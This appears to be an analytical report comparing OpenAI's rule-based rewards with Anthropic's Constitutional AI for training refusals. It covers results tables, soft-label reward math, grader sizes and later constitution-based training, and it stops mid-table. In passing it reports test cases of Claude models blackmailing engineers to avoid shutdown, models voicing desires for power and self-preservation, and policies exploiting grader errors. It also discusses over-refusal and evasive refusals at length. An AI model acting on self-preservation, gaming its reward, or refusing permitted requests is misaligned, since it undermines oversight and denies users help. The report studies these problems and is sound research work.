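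Small differences also warrant caution. The team averaged the automated scores over five copies of each model, saved toward the end of training. Copies from one training run are probably more alike than models from separate runs, so the standard errors may understate the true uncertainty. The human evaluators knew the policy well, which helps accuracy, but they had also developed the method.

Training on the rules did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the helpful-only model scored 75.9%, the human-data model 75.6% and the RBR model 74.4%, with standard errors just under a point. Scores on three other tests were similarly close.

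These tests are easy by 2026 standards. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI still used a "not_unsafe" score, but applied it to difficult conversations from real use because models had nearly reached the maximum on its earlier standard tests. Developers can also now improve safety and usefulness together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

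### The results on style

Mu and colleagues report their style scores in an appendix table of medium models, where the headings for safety and usefulness appear to be swapped. As printed, the human-data model gives unsafe responses about 25% of the time and almost never over-refuses, the opposite of its large version. Mu and colleagues also report in the main text that over-refusal fell 16 points when they added the rules to the human-data reward model, but this change (from 75.3% to 91.7%) appears under the safety heading. Several other statements in the text fit the table only if its headings are swapped.

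One statement, about a model the team trained on outdated safety data, fits the headings as printed, so that model's figures may be in a different order from the rest. The table below swaps the two headings and omits that model. The style column is not affected.

| Medium model | Ideal style | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 0.0% | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human data | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |
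| Human data, cut to 518 responses | 1.2% | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| RBR | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Human-data reward model plus RBR | 83.5% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| RBR example answers, but no RBR in reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| RBR without its example answers | 61.7% | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| RBR without the reward model's score on safety prompts | 74.4% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| RBR, hand-set weights | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
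| RBR, hand-set weights × 10 | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |

The human-data model gave an ideal refusal to 93.8% of the prompts that called for one, 17 points more than the RBR model. This is awkward for RBRs, whose main attraction is detailed control over refusals. Some of the gap arises because an unsafe answer to a harmful request also counts as a failure of style, and the RBR model gave more unsafe answers. Those answers probably don't explain the whole gap, since the two models' safety scores differ by only about 5 points.

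The scoring should have favored the RBR model, because the team measured style with the same propositions and the same size of grader that it had used in the rule-based reward. The test prompts were new, and the team turned the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts instead of using the fitted weights. Still, if the grader misjudges some kind of refusal, the RBR model could have learned to exploit the mistake, while the human-data model never trained against the grader. The human-data model's lead is therefore more convincing than an RBR lead would have been. The exact percentages are less certain, because Mu and colleagues report no human ratings of style.

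The helpful-only model could score zero and still refuse some requests, because one superfluous sentence is enough to fail the metric. The large helpful-only model's moralizing refusal to explain how to create a bomb would fail, for example. The human-data and RBR models were terser. When asked for malicious code and for bomb-making instructions, the human-data model replied both times, "Sorry, but I can't help you with that." The RBR model replied both times, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." Both replies are ideal under the policy. These are only a few examples that the team chose to print, but they show that two models can follow the same style rules and still sound slightly different.

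### The reward keeps the style in place

Example answers teach a model the prescribed style, but reinforcement learning can remove it. After fine-tuning on the RBR example answers, the medium model had a style score of 56.2%. When the team then applied reinforcement learning with the helpful-only reward model and no rules, the score fell to zero. When they included the rules, it rose from 56.2% to 76.7%. A model trained with the rules but without the example answers still reached 61.7%.

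A helpful-only reward model isn't trained to prefer terse refusals. When OpenAI's team plotted its scores for requests that called for a hard refusal, the scores did not separate perfect refusals from flawed ones, or even from answers with disallowed content. The policy model lost its refusal style during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reward model scored other responses higher, perhaps longer or more explanatory ones, and that the policy model moved toward them. So a developer can't just fine-tune a model on well-written refusals and expect their style to survive reinforcement learning on a different reward.

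The example answers still reduced over-refusal. The RBR model refused 11.2% of harmless prompts without them, compared with 6.3% with them. Removing the reward model's score on safety prompts made less difference, lowering style and usefulness by about 2 points each. The rules can evidently produce most of the refusal behavior on their own, but a reward model that scores good answers highly helps a little with over-refusal.

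The strength of the rules also matters. With hand-set weights at their original strength, the model refused harmful requests fairly reliably but almost never in the ideal style. At ten times that strength, the style score rose to 67.5% and safety came close to the human-data model's, but the model refused 12.3% of harmless prompts. The fitted weights gave somewhat lower safety, but better style and less over-refusal than either hand-set version. One likely reason is that the hand-set weights apply only to classes, so two refusals in the same class get the same credit even if one has a single fault and the other has four.

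### Smaller graders and different prompts

The team repeated the medium-model training with graders of four sizes. As the grader grew, safety barely changed and over-refusal fell. Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the two in the middle, and good again with the largest.

Mu and colleagues suggest that a very small grader mainly encourages refusal, so the policy model learns to refuse well but does it too often. A somewhat better grader lets the policy model refuse less often but doesn't recognize good style, and only the largest manages both. Their data on the graders makes the part about over-refusal easy to believe:

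| | Smallest | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on all propositions | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy: contains a short apology | 38.5% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy: states inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy: adds further content | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy: is judgmental | 77.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
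| Accuracy: fully complies | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |
| Flawed response outscores ideal one, hard refusals | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Flawed response outscores ideal one, compliance | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

The last two rows show results for the complete reward, including the reward model's score, before any reinforcement learning. With the smallest grader, a flawed response to a harmless request scored higher than the ideal answer in nearly a third of comparisons. Such a reward gives the policy model a much weaker incentive to answer harmless requests, which naturally leads to over-refusal.

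The complete reward worked surprisingly well even with the smallest grader, whose average accuracy was below 50%. For hard refusals, the ideal response still won about 95% of comparisons. The reward uses the grader's probabilities, not just its verdicts. A grader that outputs "yes" for nearly everything may still give "yes" a slightly higher probability when it is correct, and the fitted weights can use that difference.

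Another possible explanation for the U-shaped style curve is the graders' accuracy on the proposition about further content, which follows the same shape. An ideal hard refusal must add nothing after the apology and the statement of inability. The smallest and largest graders judged this correctly about 90% of the time, while the two in the middle were right only 8% to 10% of the time. A grader that misses extra sentences does little to train the policy model to leave them out. But the match could be a coincidence, because the smallest grader may have scored well only because it output "yes" for almost everything and most of the test responses did contain further content.

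Using more of the safety prompts during reinforcement learning improved the policy model's safety and slightly increased over-refusal, but it improved style the most. Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts traded safety directly against over-refusal. The number of prompts used to fit the weights mattered much less, and about 300 in each category were enough for a low error rate.

With the team's default settings, the RBR model wrote soft refusals poorly, even though the rules described them in detail. The policy model had little training on them, because prompts that called for soft refusals were only about a quarter as common as harmless ones. When the team made the two about equally common, soft-refusal style improved without harming the other scores.

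One printed example from the large models illustrates the effect of the soft-refusal rules. A user asked about methods of suicide. The human-data model expressed sympathy and told the user to reach out to someone, but the team marked this response down for not mentioning professional help. The RBR model acknowledged the user's feelings, suggested a mental health professional and declined the request.

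A high style score shows only that a model followed OpenAI's policy at the time, and OpenAI has since changed its view of what a good refusal looks like. Under the safe-completion approach that Yuan and colleagues developed for GPT-5, a model that has to refuse should give "a brief rationale and constructive alternatives." In their example, a user asks for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. GPT-5 declined, explained that the details could enable harm, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers. Most of that response would have been faulty under the 2024 rules. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model with refusal-based training, gave full instructions for one wording of the request, but gave a perfect hard refusal by the 2024 standard when the same information was requested in different words.

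### Did the human comparison data lose detail?

Mu and colleagues' main evidence that comparison data can lose rules is their first human-data model, which refused every harmless test request because its data held too few low-ranked refusals. The instructions asked annotators for varied responses but didn't specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among their responses, and the team discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished. They then added refusals from a handwritten list of about 50 to the data, and all the human-data results above come from models trained after that fix. This small change was enough to stop the model from refusing everything, so the failure came more from missing examples than from lost detail.

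The repaired models give better evidence, though it is mixed. The medium human-data model still refused about 25% of harmless prompts. Adding the rules to its reward cut that to about 8%, so the reward model had evidently not fully learned when to answer. But it had learned refusal style very well. The trained model followed the annotators' preference for terse refusals more consistently than the RBR model followed the rules, and adding the rules lowered its style score from 93.8% to 83.5%. One possible reason for the drop is that rules against over-refusal also made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. The style results contradict the idea that comparison data necessarily loses the details of style.

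To teach style this way, annotators rated four responses to each of roughly 5,900 training prompts, or more than 23,000 responses. The rule-based method used 518 human-labeled responses. When the team cut the human data to the same number, the style score fell to 1.2%. The comparison is only approximate because different people labeled the two sets. It still supports the claim that written rules can produce fairly good refusal style with far fewer human labels, which is more modest than the claim about lost detail.

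A cleaner test would keep the judge the same and change only how its judgments are used to train the policy model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reports a test close to this, done at Google with models that summarized Reddit posts. In one version, a language model compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on those comparisons. In the other, the same language model scored each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Human annotators who saw summaries from both versions side by side preferred the direct-scoring version 60% of the time.

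That result favors direct scoring, but it doesn't prove that the reward model lost information. Lee and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is that a reward model can become out of date. It is trained on responses written before reinforcement learning, so it may judge poorly once the policy model starts to write differently. The judge's task also differed, since it compared responses in one version and scored them in the other. And giving a general judgment of a summary is very different from applying a list of rules about refusals.

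Mu and colleagues' study did not include a Constitutional AI model. The human-data model is the only one in the study that learned safety from comparisons, but it is a poor substitute, partly because AI comparisons can outperform human ones on safety. In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, human evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless when the reward model had learned from AI comparisons and 76% when it had learned from human comparisons. But Lee and colleagues did not report over-refusal or refusal style in that experiment, and a model can raise its harmlessness score by refusing more often.

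## The case for constitution-guided feedback: how Anthropic's method works

Anthropic's earlier assistant was harmless partly because it refused so much. Crowdworkers compared responses to harmful requests and tended to reward the one that avoided the subject. Trained on these comparisons, the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. Once a user had written something objectionable, it could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation.

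Bai and colleagues aimed to use Constitutional AI to train a model that refuses to help with unethical requests but always engages with the person and explains its objection. They argue that refusals with explanations are more transparent and conflict less with helpfulness than refusals without them. Explanations also matter for later training, because if "I can't answer that" gets the highest safety score, intensive training on harmful prompts will produce a model that simply refuses to help.

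Their other main argument is that anyone can read a page of principles, while training from human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. Companies often keep those labels private, and even when they publish them, nobody can read that many and work out what they mean as a whole. Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitution" partly to emphasize that every developer of a general AI system chooses some principles for it, even if those principles stay hidden.

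This makes the instructions readable, but not the training signal. The feedback model used the principles to produce nearly 183,000 comparisons, which are as hard to survey as human ones, and the list of principles doesn't show how the model interpreted a word like "ethical". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automation can obscure how a system makes decisions. As a partial remedy, they have models write out their reasoning during training.

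### Critique and revision

The first stage produces example answers that no human has written. Bai and colleagues started with a helpful-only model and 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model generated the rest. For each prompt:

1. The helpful-only model answers, often harmfully.
2. The program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision.
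3. The model criticizes its answer, then rewrites it.
4. The program draws again and repeats the process on the new version, until there are four revisions.

Many of the principles overlap, covering anything harmful, unethical or illegal in slightly different words. Others are narrower, such as one on gender bias, one on whether the answer suits young children, and one on what a sensitive friend or therapist would say.

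In one printed example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first recommended taking small items at a busy time of day. In its first revision, it advised strongly against theft and suggested food banks for someone who couldn't afford groceries. The model called this answer perfect in its second critique, but asked for stronger discouragement in its third. In the fourth, probably applying the principle about children, it objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for them. The final version no longer mentioned the law.

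The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, skipping them and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well, but the team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more visible. Using more principles didn't improve the revisions' harmlessness scores, but it made the revisions more varied, which gives reinforcement learning more kinds of response to try.

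Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions. To preserve helpfulness, they added two answers from the helpful-only model for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. This stage probably sets much of the refusal style, because the revisions were rarely evasive. The earlier answer about the neighbor's wifi, which mentions privacy and legal trouble, is one of these revisions.

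### Turning comparisons into a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them. The feedback model is normally a pretrained model with no further training. Its input contains a few worked examples, the conversation, a principle, and the two responses labeled A and B. The input ends with "The answer is:", so the model's next token is its choice.

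The program again draws the principle at random from a set of 16, written separately from the first set. Most are instructions to choose the less harmful or more ethical response, and one is to choose the response that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Three also include warnings against preachy, accusatory or condescending answers. The team had found that such wording seemed to reduce overreactions.

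Mu and colleagues' complaint that general principles leave refusal style to the judging model is therefore only partly fair. Some of Anthropic's principles cover tone, but none of the 16 mentions apologies or length, or requires the model to explain a refusal. The explanations in the model's refusals probably came from the first stage, which included two revision requests to address harmful assumptions politely. Both responses in each pair then came from a model trained on those revisions, so the feedback model can't have judged many terse refusals.

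The feedback model's vote becomes a soft label, which records a probability instead of a winner. Suppose it compares a mild and a stern refusal to help with the wifi request, and gives "A" a probability of 0.28 and "B" a probability of 0.12. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.7 and 0.3. If *p* is the label for response A, the usual loss for training a reward model on it is

$$-p\,\log \sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

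where *r_A* and *r_B* are the reward model's scores. With *p* = 1, this is the loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for human choices. For any other *p*, the loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training on a label of 0.7 pushes the gap between the two responses' scores toward about 0.85. Training on a hard label, always 0 or 1, pushes the gap to grow without limit, even when the decision was close. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate. Answers it gave a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time.

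The team also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before it chooses. This made larger models better at picking the less harmful response, but the written reasoning usually ends by naming the better response, which pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1 even in borderline cases. A label of 0.99 trains the preference model to score the two responses about 4.6 apart, more than five times the gap for a label of 0.7.

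Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these labels, lowering any probability above 60% to 60% and raising any below 40% to 40%. This meant that no single label could train toward a gap of more than about 0.41 between the two responses' scores. The labels still recorded which response was preferred, but strong preferences counted no more than moderate ones. Limits of 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without clamping, the policy model learned to give more extreme responses, presumably because it could earn much higher scores by going further in whatever direction the principles favored. Even with clamping, too much reinforcement learning led to harsh answers and stock phrases of reassurance.

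The reward model learned from the 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned model further, using the prompts from the first stage and about 965,000 new ones written by a language model. Constitutional AI needs no human labels for harmfulness, but people still supplied the helpfulness labels, many of the prompts and the worked examples.

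### What crowdworkers preferred

Bai and colleagues compared their 52-billion-parameter models with two others of the same size. One was a helpful-only model, and the other, the human-feedback model, had learned from human comparisons about both helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two responses at each turn, making 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness. The team converted these choices to Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

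The models trained with Constitutional AI were clearly more harmless than the human-feedback model, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Written reasoning in the feedback step made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. A model trained only with the first stage, fine-tuning on the revisions without reinforcement learning, was less harmless than the human-feedback model.

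However, the comparison was not quite fair to human feedback. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers comparing the models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The workers who had labeled the human-feedback model's training data had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion, so that model was judged by a standard it had not been trained to meet. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to increasing evasiveness.

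The human-feedback model also became steadily less harmful during training by a second measure. For this measure, the team trained a language model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to responses to 64 hand-picked prompts. The crowdworker results show that Constitutional AI produced a model that suited Anthropic's new preference for engagement, but not that AI comparisons would beat human comparisons collected under the same instructions.

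"Evasive" covers two faults, refusing harmless questions (over-refusal) and refusing harmful ones without explanation. The human-feedback model over-refused when asked about the best career path for a woman, replying that it was unable to respond. When asked why Muslims are terrorists, it replied, "I'm sorry. I won't respond," while the model trained with Constitutional AI called the idea a harmful stereotype and explained why. The two models' replies here differ mostly in style. Bai and colleagues report that their model was "virtually never evasive" but do not measure over-refusal separately.

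Engagement also caused problems. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", the new model condemned the stereotype at length and then suggested therapy. It also gave a US suicide-prevention number to a user who felt depressed and hadn't mentioned a country. Some of OpenAI's annotators had favored the same practice, so replacing annotators with a model evidently didn't remove the assumption that users are in the US.

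### One general principle or many specific ones

Anthropic says it chose the 2022 principles in an ad hoc way. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how much the content of the principles matters and whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity," could replace a list.

Anthropic's researchers began with five traits that the usual harmlessness training handled poorly: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. For each trait, a language model generated questions likely to expose it, and a small model trained only to be helpful wrote pairs of answers. A feedback model with 175 billion parameters compared the answers using one of four principles about that trait. The researchers then trained a reward model on these comparisons,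 which this report calls the specific reward model.

For the general version, the team wrote nine principles that all express the same idea, including one about which response "is less risky for humanity in the long run." In their cleanest comparison, the team trained both reward models on the same questions and pairs of answers, changing only the principles used to label the pairs.

The researchers then tested whether each reward model scored a harmless answer above a risky one. The specific reward model did slightly better on average across nine sets of questions about these and closely related traits, though the two models were nearly equal on some traits. The general model did worst on self-identity, where it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is only weakly connected to the good of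 humanity.

The general reward model, however, was better at picking the response that crowdworkers had unanimously judged less harmful, although neither set of principles mentions ordinary harmfulness directly. A further version, trained on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, outperformed a reward model trained on human comparisons about harm. Specific principles worked best on the traits they named, but the general principle covered more of what they left out. Glaese and colleagues' short rules for Sparrow had missed some harms for a similar reason.

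General principles also needed a capable model. They worked well on the traits only at 175 billion parameters, where they did much better than at 52 billion. This requirement is unlikely to be an obstacle for the leading models of 2026.

Kundu and colleagues next trained three policy models from the same starting point:

| Principles behind the AI comparisons | Human helpfulness data in the reward model | Result |
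|---|---|---|
| 2022 harmlessness principles | Yes | Helpful and harmless, but still expressed some interest in power and survival |
| Good of humanity | Yes | Nearly as helpful and harmless, with much less interest in power and survival |
| Good of humanity | No | Became evasive after about 250 training steps |

The third model is the most relevant to refusals. When a user asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it replied that it wasn't designed to advise on such questions and recommended human experts. Crowdworkers rated it less and less helpful as training went on. Kundu and colleagues attribute its evasiveness mainly to a lack of helpfulness data. If they are right, Constitutional AI's engaging style depends on the human comparisons used to train the reward model as well as on the constitution.

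"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" concludes that detailed principles still give finer control over particular harms. It also warns that a general principle leaves the judgment of what is good for humanity to the model, and that this judgment will depend on the model's pretraining data and probably vary by language. But even the paper's specific principles are broader than OpenAI's propositions, and it did not test any that prescribe how to word a refusal.

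### A constitution that gives reasons

Anthropic has since moved away from lists. Its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the old constitution as a set of standalone principles and argues that models need to understand why their developers want certain behavior. The new constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic was already using a version of it in late 2025, when a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce that version from its training.

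*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to argue a model out of. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. The document therefore has only seven absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, on things such as serious help with weapons of mass destruction. For most other requests, Claude is supposed to weigh factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the information is freely available.

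Askell and colleagues also worry that a model can learn something broad from a narrow rule. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. OpenAI's 2024 rules for soft refusals similarly require encouragement to seek professional help, but only in conversations about self-harm. Askell and colleagues present the worry as their current understanding and cite no experiment for it there.

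Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine the same message coming from 1,000 different users. If they all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should probably tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. The exercise also affects how Claude words a refusal. When it declines a request that is nearly always innocent, it can acknowledge that this user probably means no harm.

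Askell and colleagues list many faults of overcautious answers, including refusing because of unlikely harms, assuming bad intent unnecessarily, moralizing when no one asked, and sounding preachy. The response that recommended therapy would have several of these faults.

The new constitution also drops the 2022 goal that a model should always explain its refusals. Claude may keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent, as long as it is open about not helping. Askell and colleagues call this being a "transparent conscientious objector." Both companies can therefore accept a bare "I can't help with that," although Anthropic treats it as one option among several and counts it as a fault if Claude doesn't consider alternatives to outright refusal.

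Anthropic also still uses specific instructions. Askell and colleagues describe narrower guidelines for subjects such as ambiguous cybersecurity requests and medical advice. Anthropic may use some of these mainly in training and not publish them widely, so outsiders can't assume that the constitution contains every rule behind Claude's refusals.

### Anthropic's training in 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its safety training between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, after tests in which Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. Most of the results concern that kind of misconduct, not refusals, but the paper also outlines the current training.

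In the first part, Claude writes many texts that resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. A model trains on these texts before it learns to chat. This training is meant to teach it what the constitution contains and what sort of character Claude should have.

The second part uses worked answers to hard questions. In one dataset, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas they face. Claude drafts a response, then a fresh copy of Claude rewrites it to match the relevant section of the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the tests, compared with about 1% with it. Kutasov and colleagues believe that such answers work because they teach the reasons for good behavior.

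The third part, reinforcement learning in varied environments, is the closest to ordinary refusal training. The basic environments contain harmful requests and attempts to trick the model into answering them. The team added tools the model didn't need and more complex developer instructions, some of which describe a situation where helping would supposedly be acceptable. These additions made the model improve somewhat faster on the misconduct tests.

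Several parts of the 2022 procedure are still recognizable:

| 2022 procedure | What Anthropic described in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Short principles, drawn at random | One long constitution with reasons; Claude works with the relevant section |
| Critique and revision | Claude reviews and rewrites answers using the constitution |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers |
| AI comparisons under a principle | Claude uses the constitution to produce "rankings of possible responses" |
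| Reward model trained on human and AI comparisons | A reward model, with no details of its training data |
| Soft and clamped labels | No mention |
| No equivalent | Training on documents and stories |

The rankings suggest that training still uses AI comparisons, though Anthropic writes only that such data "can be used" to train future models. On its web page for *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic writes that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

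Anthropic's reward model had limits outside ordinary chat. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples in which a model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Selecting them by the reward model's score worked worse than having a language model check each one, and even the language model's checks reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They think the reward model was a poor measure of proper behavior in those situations, and they say that keeping rewards consistent with the constitution still needs work.

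## Where the two methods differ in mechanism

Anthropic has published little about its current reward model, so outsiders can compare only the original methods, from 2022 and 2024, in detail. They differ on five points:

| | Rule-based rewards | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the judging model reads | One response | Two responses to the same prompt |
| Where its judgments go | Straight into the reward | Into training data for a reward model |
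| What it has to answer | 13 to 18 yes-or-no questions | One broad question |
| What settles trade-offs | Fitted weights | The feedback model's discretion |
| Whether the model should refuse | Fixed in advance by the category of the request | Left open |

No published experiment appears to isolate just one of these differences while training a model to refuse. Most of the claims below about how they affect refusals are therefore predictions, supported by experiments on other tasks.

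### One response or two

A grader that scores one response at a time can give two bad answers the same low score, but a feedback model that compares them must choose one. Bai and colleagues gave their feedback model examples of written reasoning to imitate. In one, a user asks about drugs used in sexual assault, and both answers supply the information. The reasoning is that both answers are bad, but the one that mentions that the practice is illegal is better. A reward model trained on such labels learns to score a harmful answer higher if it comes with a warning. OpenAI's rules for hard refusals would put both answers in the "disallowed" class and count the mention of the law as a further fault.

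If a policy model mostly gave harmful answers, comparisons could teach it to add warnings before it learned to refuse. This was probably rare in Anthropic's experiments, because reinforcement learning started from a model already fine-tuned on harmless revisions.

Comparisons can also capture qualities that no proposition covers. Two refusals that each contain only an apology and a statement of inability get nearly the same rule-based reward, even if one sounds much warmer. A feedback model could consistently choose the warmer one. In OpenAI's method, only the helpful-only reward model can reward that difference.

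Judging responses separately differs less from judging them together than it seems to, because PPO reinforces a response for scoring better than expected on its prompt. Only the gaps between responses' scores matter, whichever way the judging model evaluates them.

### Direct and distilled judgments

OpenAI's grader runs throughout reinforcement learning and answers its full list of questions about every response to a safety prompt. Anthropic used its feedback model only before reinforcement learning, after which the reward model could score each response without it.

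Distillation saves computation, but the reward model can become outdated as the policy model changes. Bai and colleagues used the same fine-tuned model to write the response pairs and as the starting point for reinforcement learning, so that the policy model's responses would resemble those in the pairs. They expected this to help mainly early on, before the policy model had changed much. They also suggested updating the reward model with new AI comparisons during training, which had been valuable with human feedback. Frequent enough updates would come close to using the AI's judgments directly.

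A distilled reward is more likely to miss behavior that was rare in the comparisons used to train it. For example, one OpenAI model refused every harmless test request, although its safety comparisons came from human annotators. Distillation may also reduce the effect of the judge's random errors, because a reward model trained on many labels averages some of them out, whereas a direct grader's errors go straight into the reward. Neither approach removes errors that the judge makes consistently.

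### Narrow questions and their weights

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways of turning a list of criteria into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single score, weighing the criteria itself. OpenAI's method uses explicit aggregation. Constitutional AI is closer to implicit aggregation, though its feedback model reads one principle at a time.

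*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a weighted sum of criteria with a judge's overall score on medical advice, keeping the criteria and training algorithm fixed. It reports that training a small model on the weighted sum raised its score on the kind of criteria it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. Under a weighted sum, a model can miss the most important decision, such as sending someone to the emergency room, and make up the points with easy advice about staying hydrated. Having the judge score the same checklist as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the loss. This favors broad judgment, but most of the loss remained, and a language model, not a physician, applied the physicians' criteria.

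The problem is probably milder for hard refusals. OpenAI's list penalizes anything beyond the apology and the statement of inability, so a model has few easy ways to gain points. A response that lacks one required element also loses nearly all the credit for the "ideal" class, so the reward is not simply a sum of credits for separate elements. A similar change in the medical experiment, which gave credit for a group of criteria only if all of them were met, recovered about a third of the loss. Soft refusals leave more room for padding because they have more required and desired elements, each of which can also earn credit separately.

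How much a trait changes the reward depends on the grader as well as the trait's fitted weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects, even if the judge correctly separates good responses from bad ones. Suppose a grader gives the apology proposition 0.95 when a response contains an apology and 0.05 when it doesn't, but gives the judgmental proposition only 0.6 for judgmental responses and 0.4 for others. With weights of equal size, an apology changes the reward 4.5 times as much as judgmental language does. OpenAI's fitting step can correct for this because it uses the grader's actual probabilities, while hand-set weights can't. According to the same paper, a confident judge's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, where they carry little more information than a yes or no.

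*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that weights made little difference when a judge's verdicts on each criterion were kept fixed and only the way they were combined changed. Weighting added 0.27 percentage points of accuracy with one judge, while a flat list did best with another. However, that experiment evaluated finished responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy model keeps moving toward responses that the formula scores too highly, which may be why the formula mattered much more in the medical experiment.

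Constitutional AI has no such weights to inspect. The feedback model weighs politeness against harm anew in each comparison, using a principle drawn at random, so the labels average over 16 versions of the question. Bai and colleagues found that this variety made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. The balance between harmlessness and helpfulness also depends on the mix of AI and human comparisons in the reward model's training data. Changing that balance requires training a new reward model, whereas OpenAI's method needs only new weights.

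These differences suggest that rule-based rewards should produce more uniform refusals. With these rewards, a given fault has the same weight in every hard refusal, whoever is asking. A feedback model can give warmth more weight when the user is a worried parent than when the user is boasting about a planned burglary.

### A response type fixed in advance

OpenAI's method fixes the response type first, so the weights don't balance refusing against complying. If the type is a hard refusal, a partly helpful answer can only lose points. For example, if a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi, a refusal that suggests asking the neighbor for a guest password is no longer ideal because it adds content. Anthropic's feedback model would probably choose that refusal over a bare one, since one of the 16 principles is to choose the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless."

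Fixed response types probably push a model toward either full compliance or bare refusal, with a sharp boundary between them. They also make that boundary depend on automatic labels, which are sometimes wrong. Comparing responses against a constitution allows partial help but gives the developer less control over where refusal begins.

Anthropic sorted its prompts into only two groups, one for judging harmlessness and one for judging helpfulness. The resulting reward model scored responses to both groups without a specified response type.

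### The wifi request under a constitution

The four example responses to "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" show how the two methods can give different results. One refuses tersely, one refuses and adds that only a dishonest person would ask, one explains that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and could bring legal trouble, and one complies.

Suppose a feedback model compares the explanatory refusal with the terse one. Thirteen of Anthropic's 16 principles contain no warning against preachy, accusatory or condescending answers. Under those, it might give the explanatory refusal a probability of 0.75, since that response shows more ethical awareness. Under the other three, it might be undecided, at 0.50. Averaged over random draws, the label is

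$$\frac{13 \times 0.75 + 3 \times 0.50}{16} \approx 0.70$$

Here are invented but plausible averages for all six pairs:

| Comparison | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|
| Explanatory or terse | 0.70 |
| Explanatory or judgmental | 0.85 |
| Explanatory or compliant | 0.95 |
| Terse or judgmental | 0.70 |
| Terse or compliant | 0.89 |
| Judgmental or compliant | 0.77 |

A reward model trained on these soft labels would learn roughly the following scores, with the compliant answer set to zero:

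| Response | Score from comparisons | Rank | Rule-based reward | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
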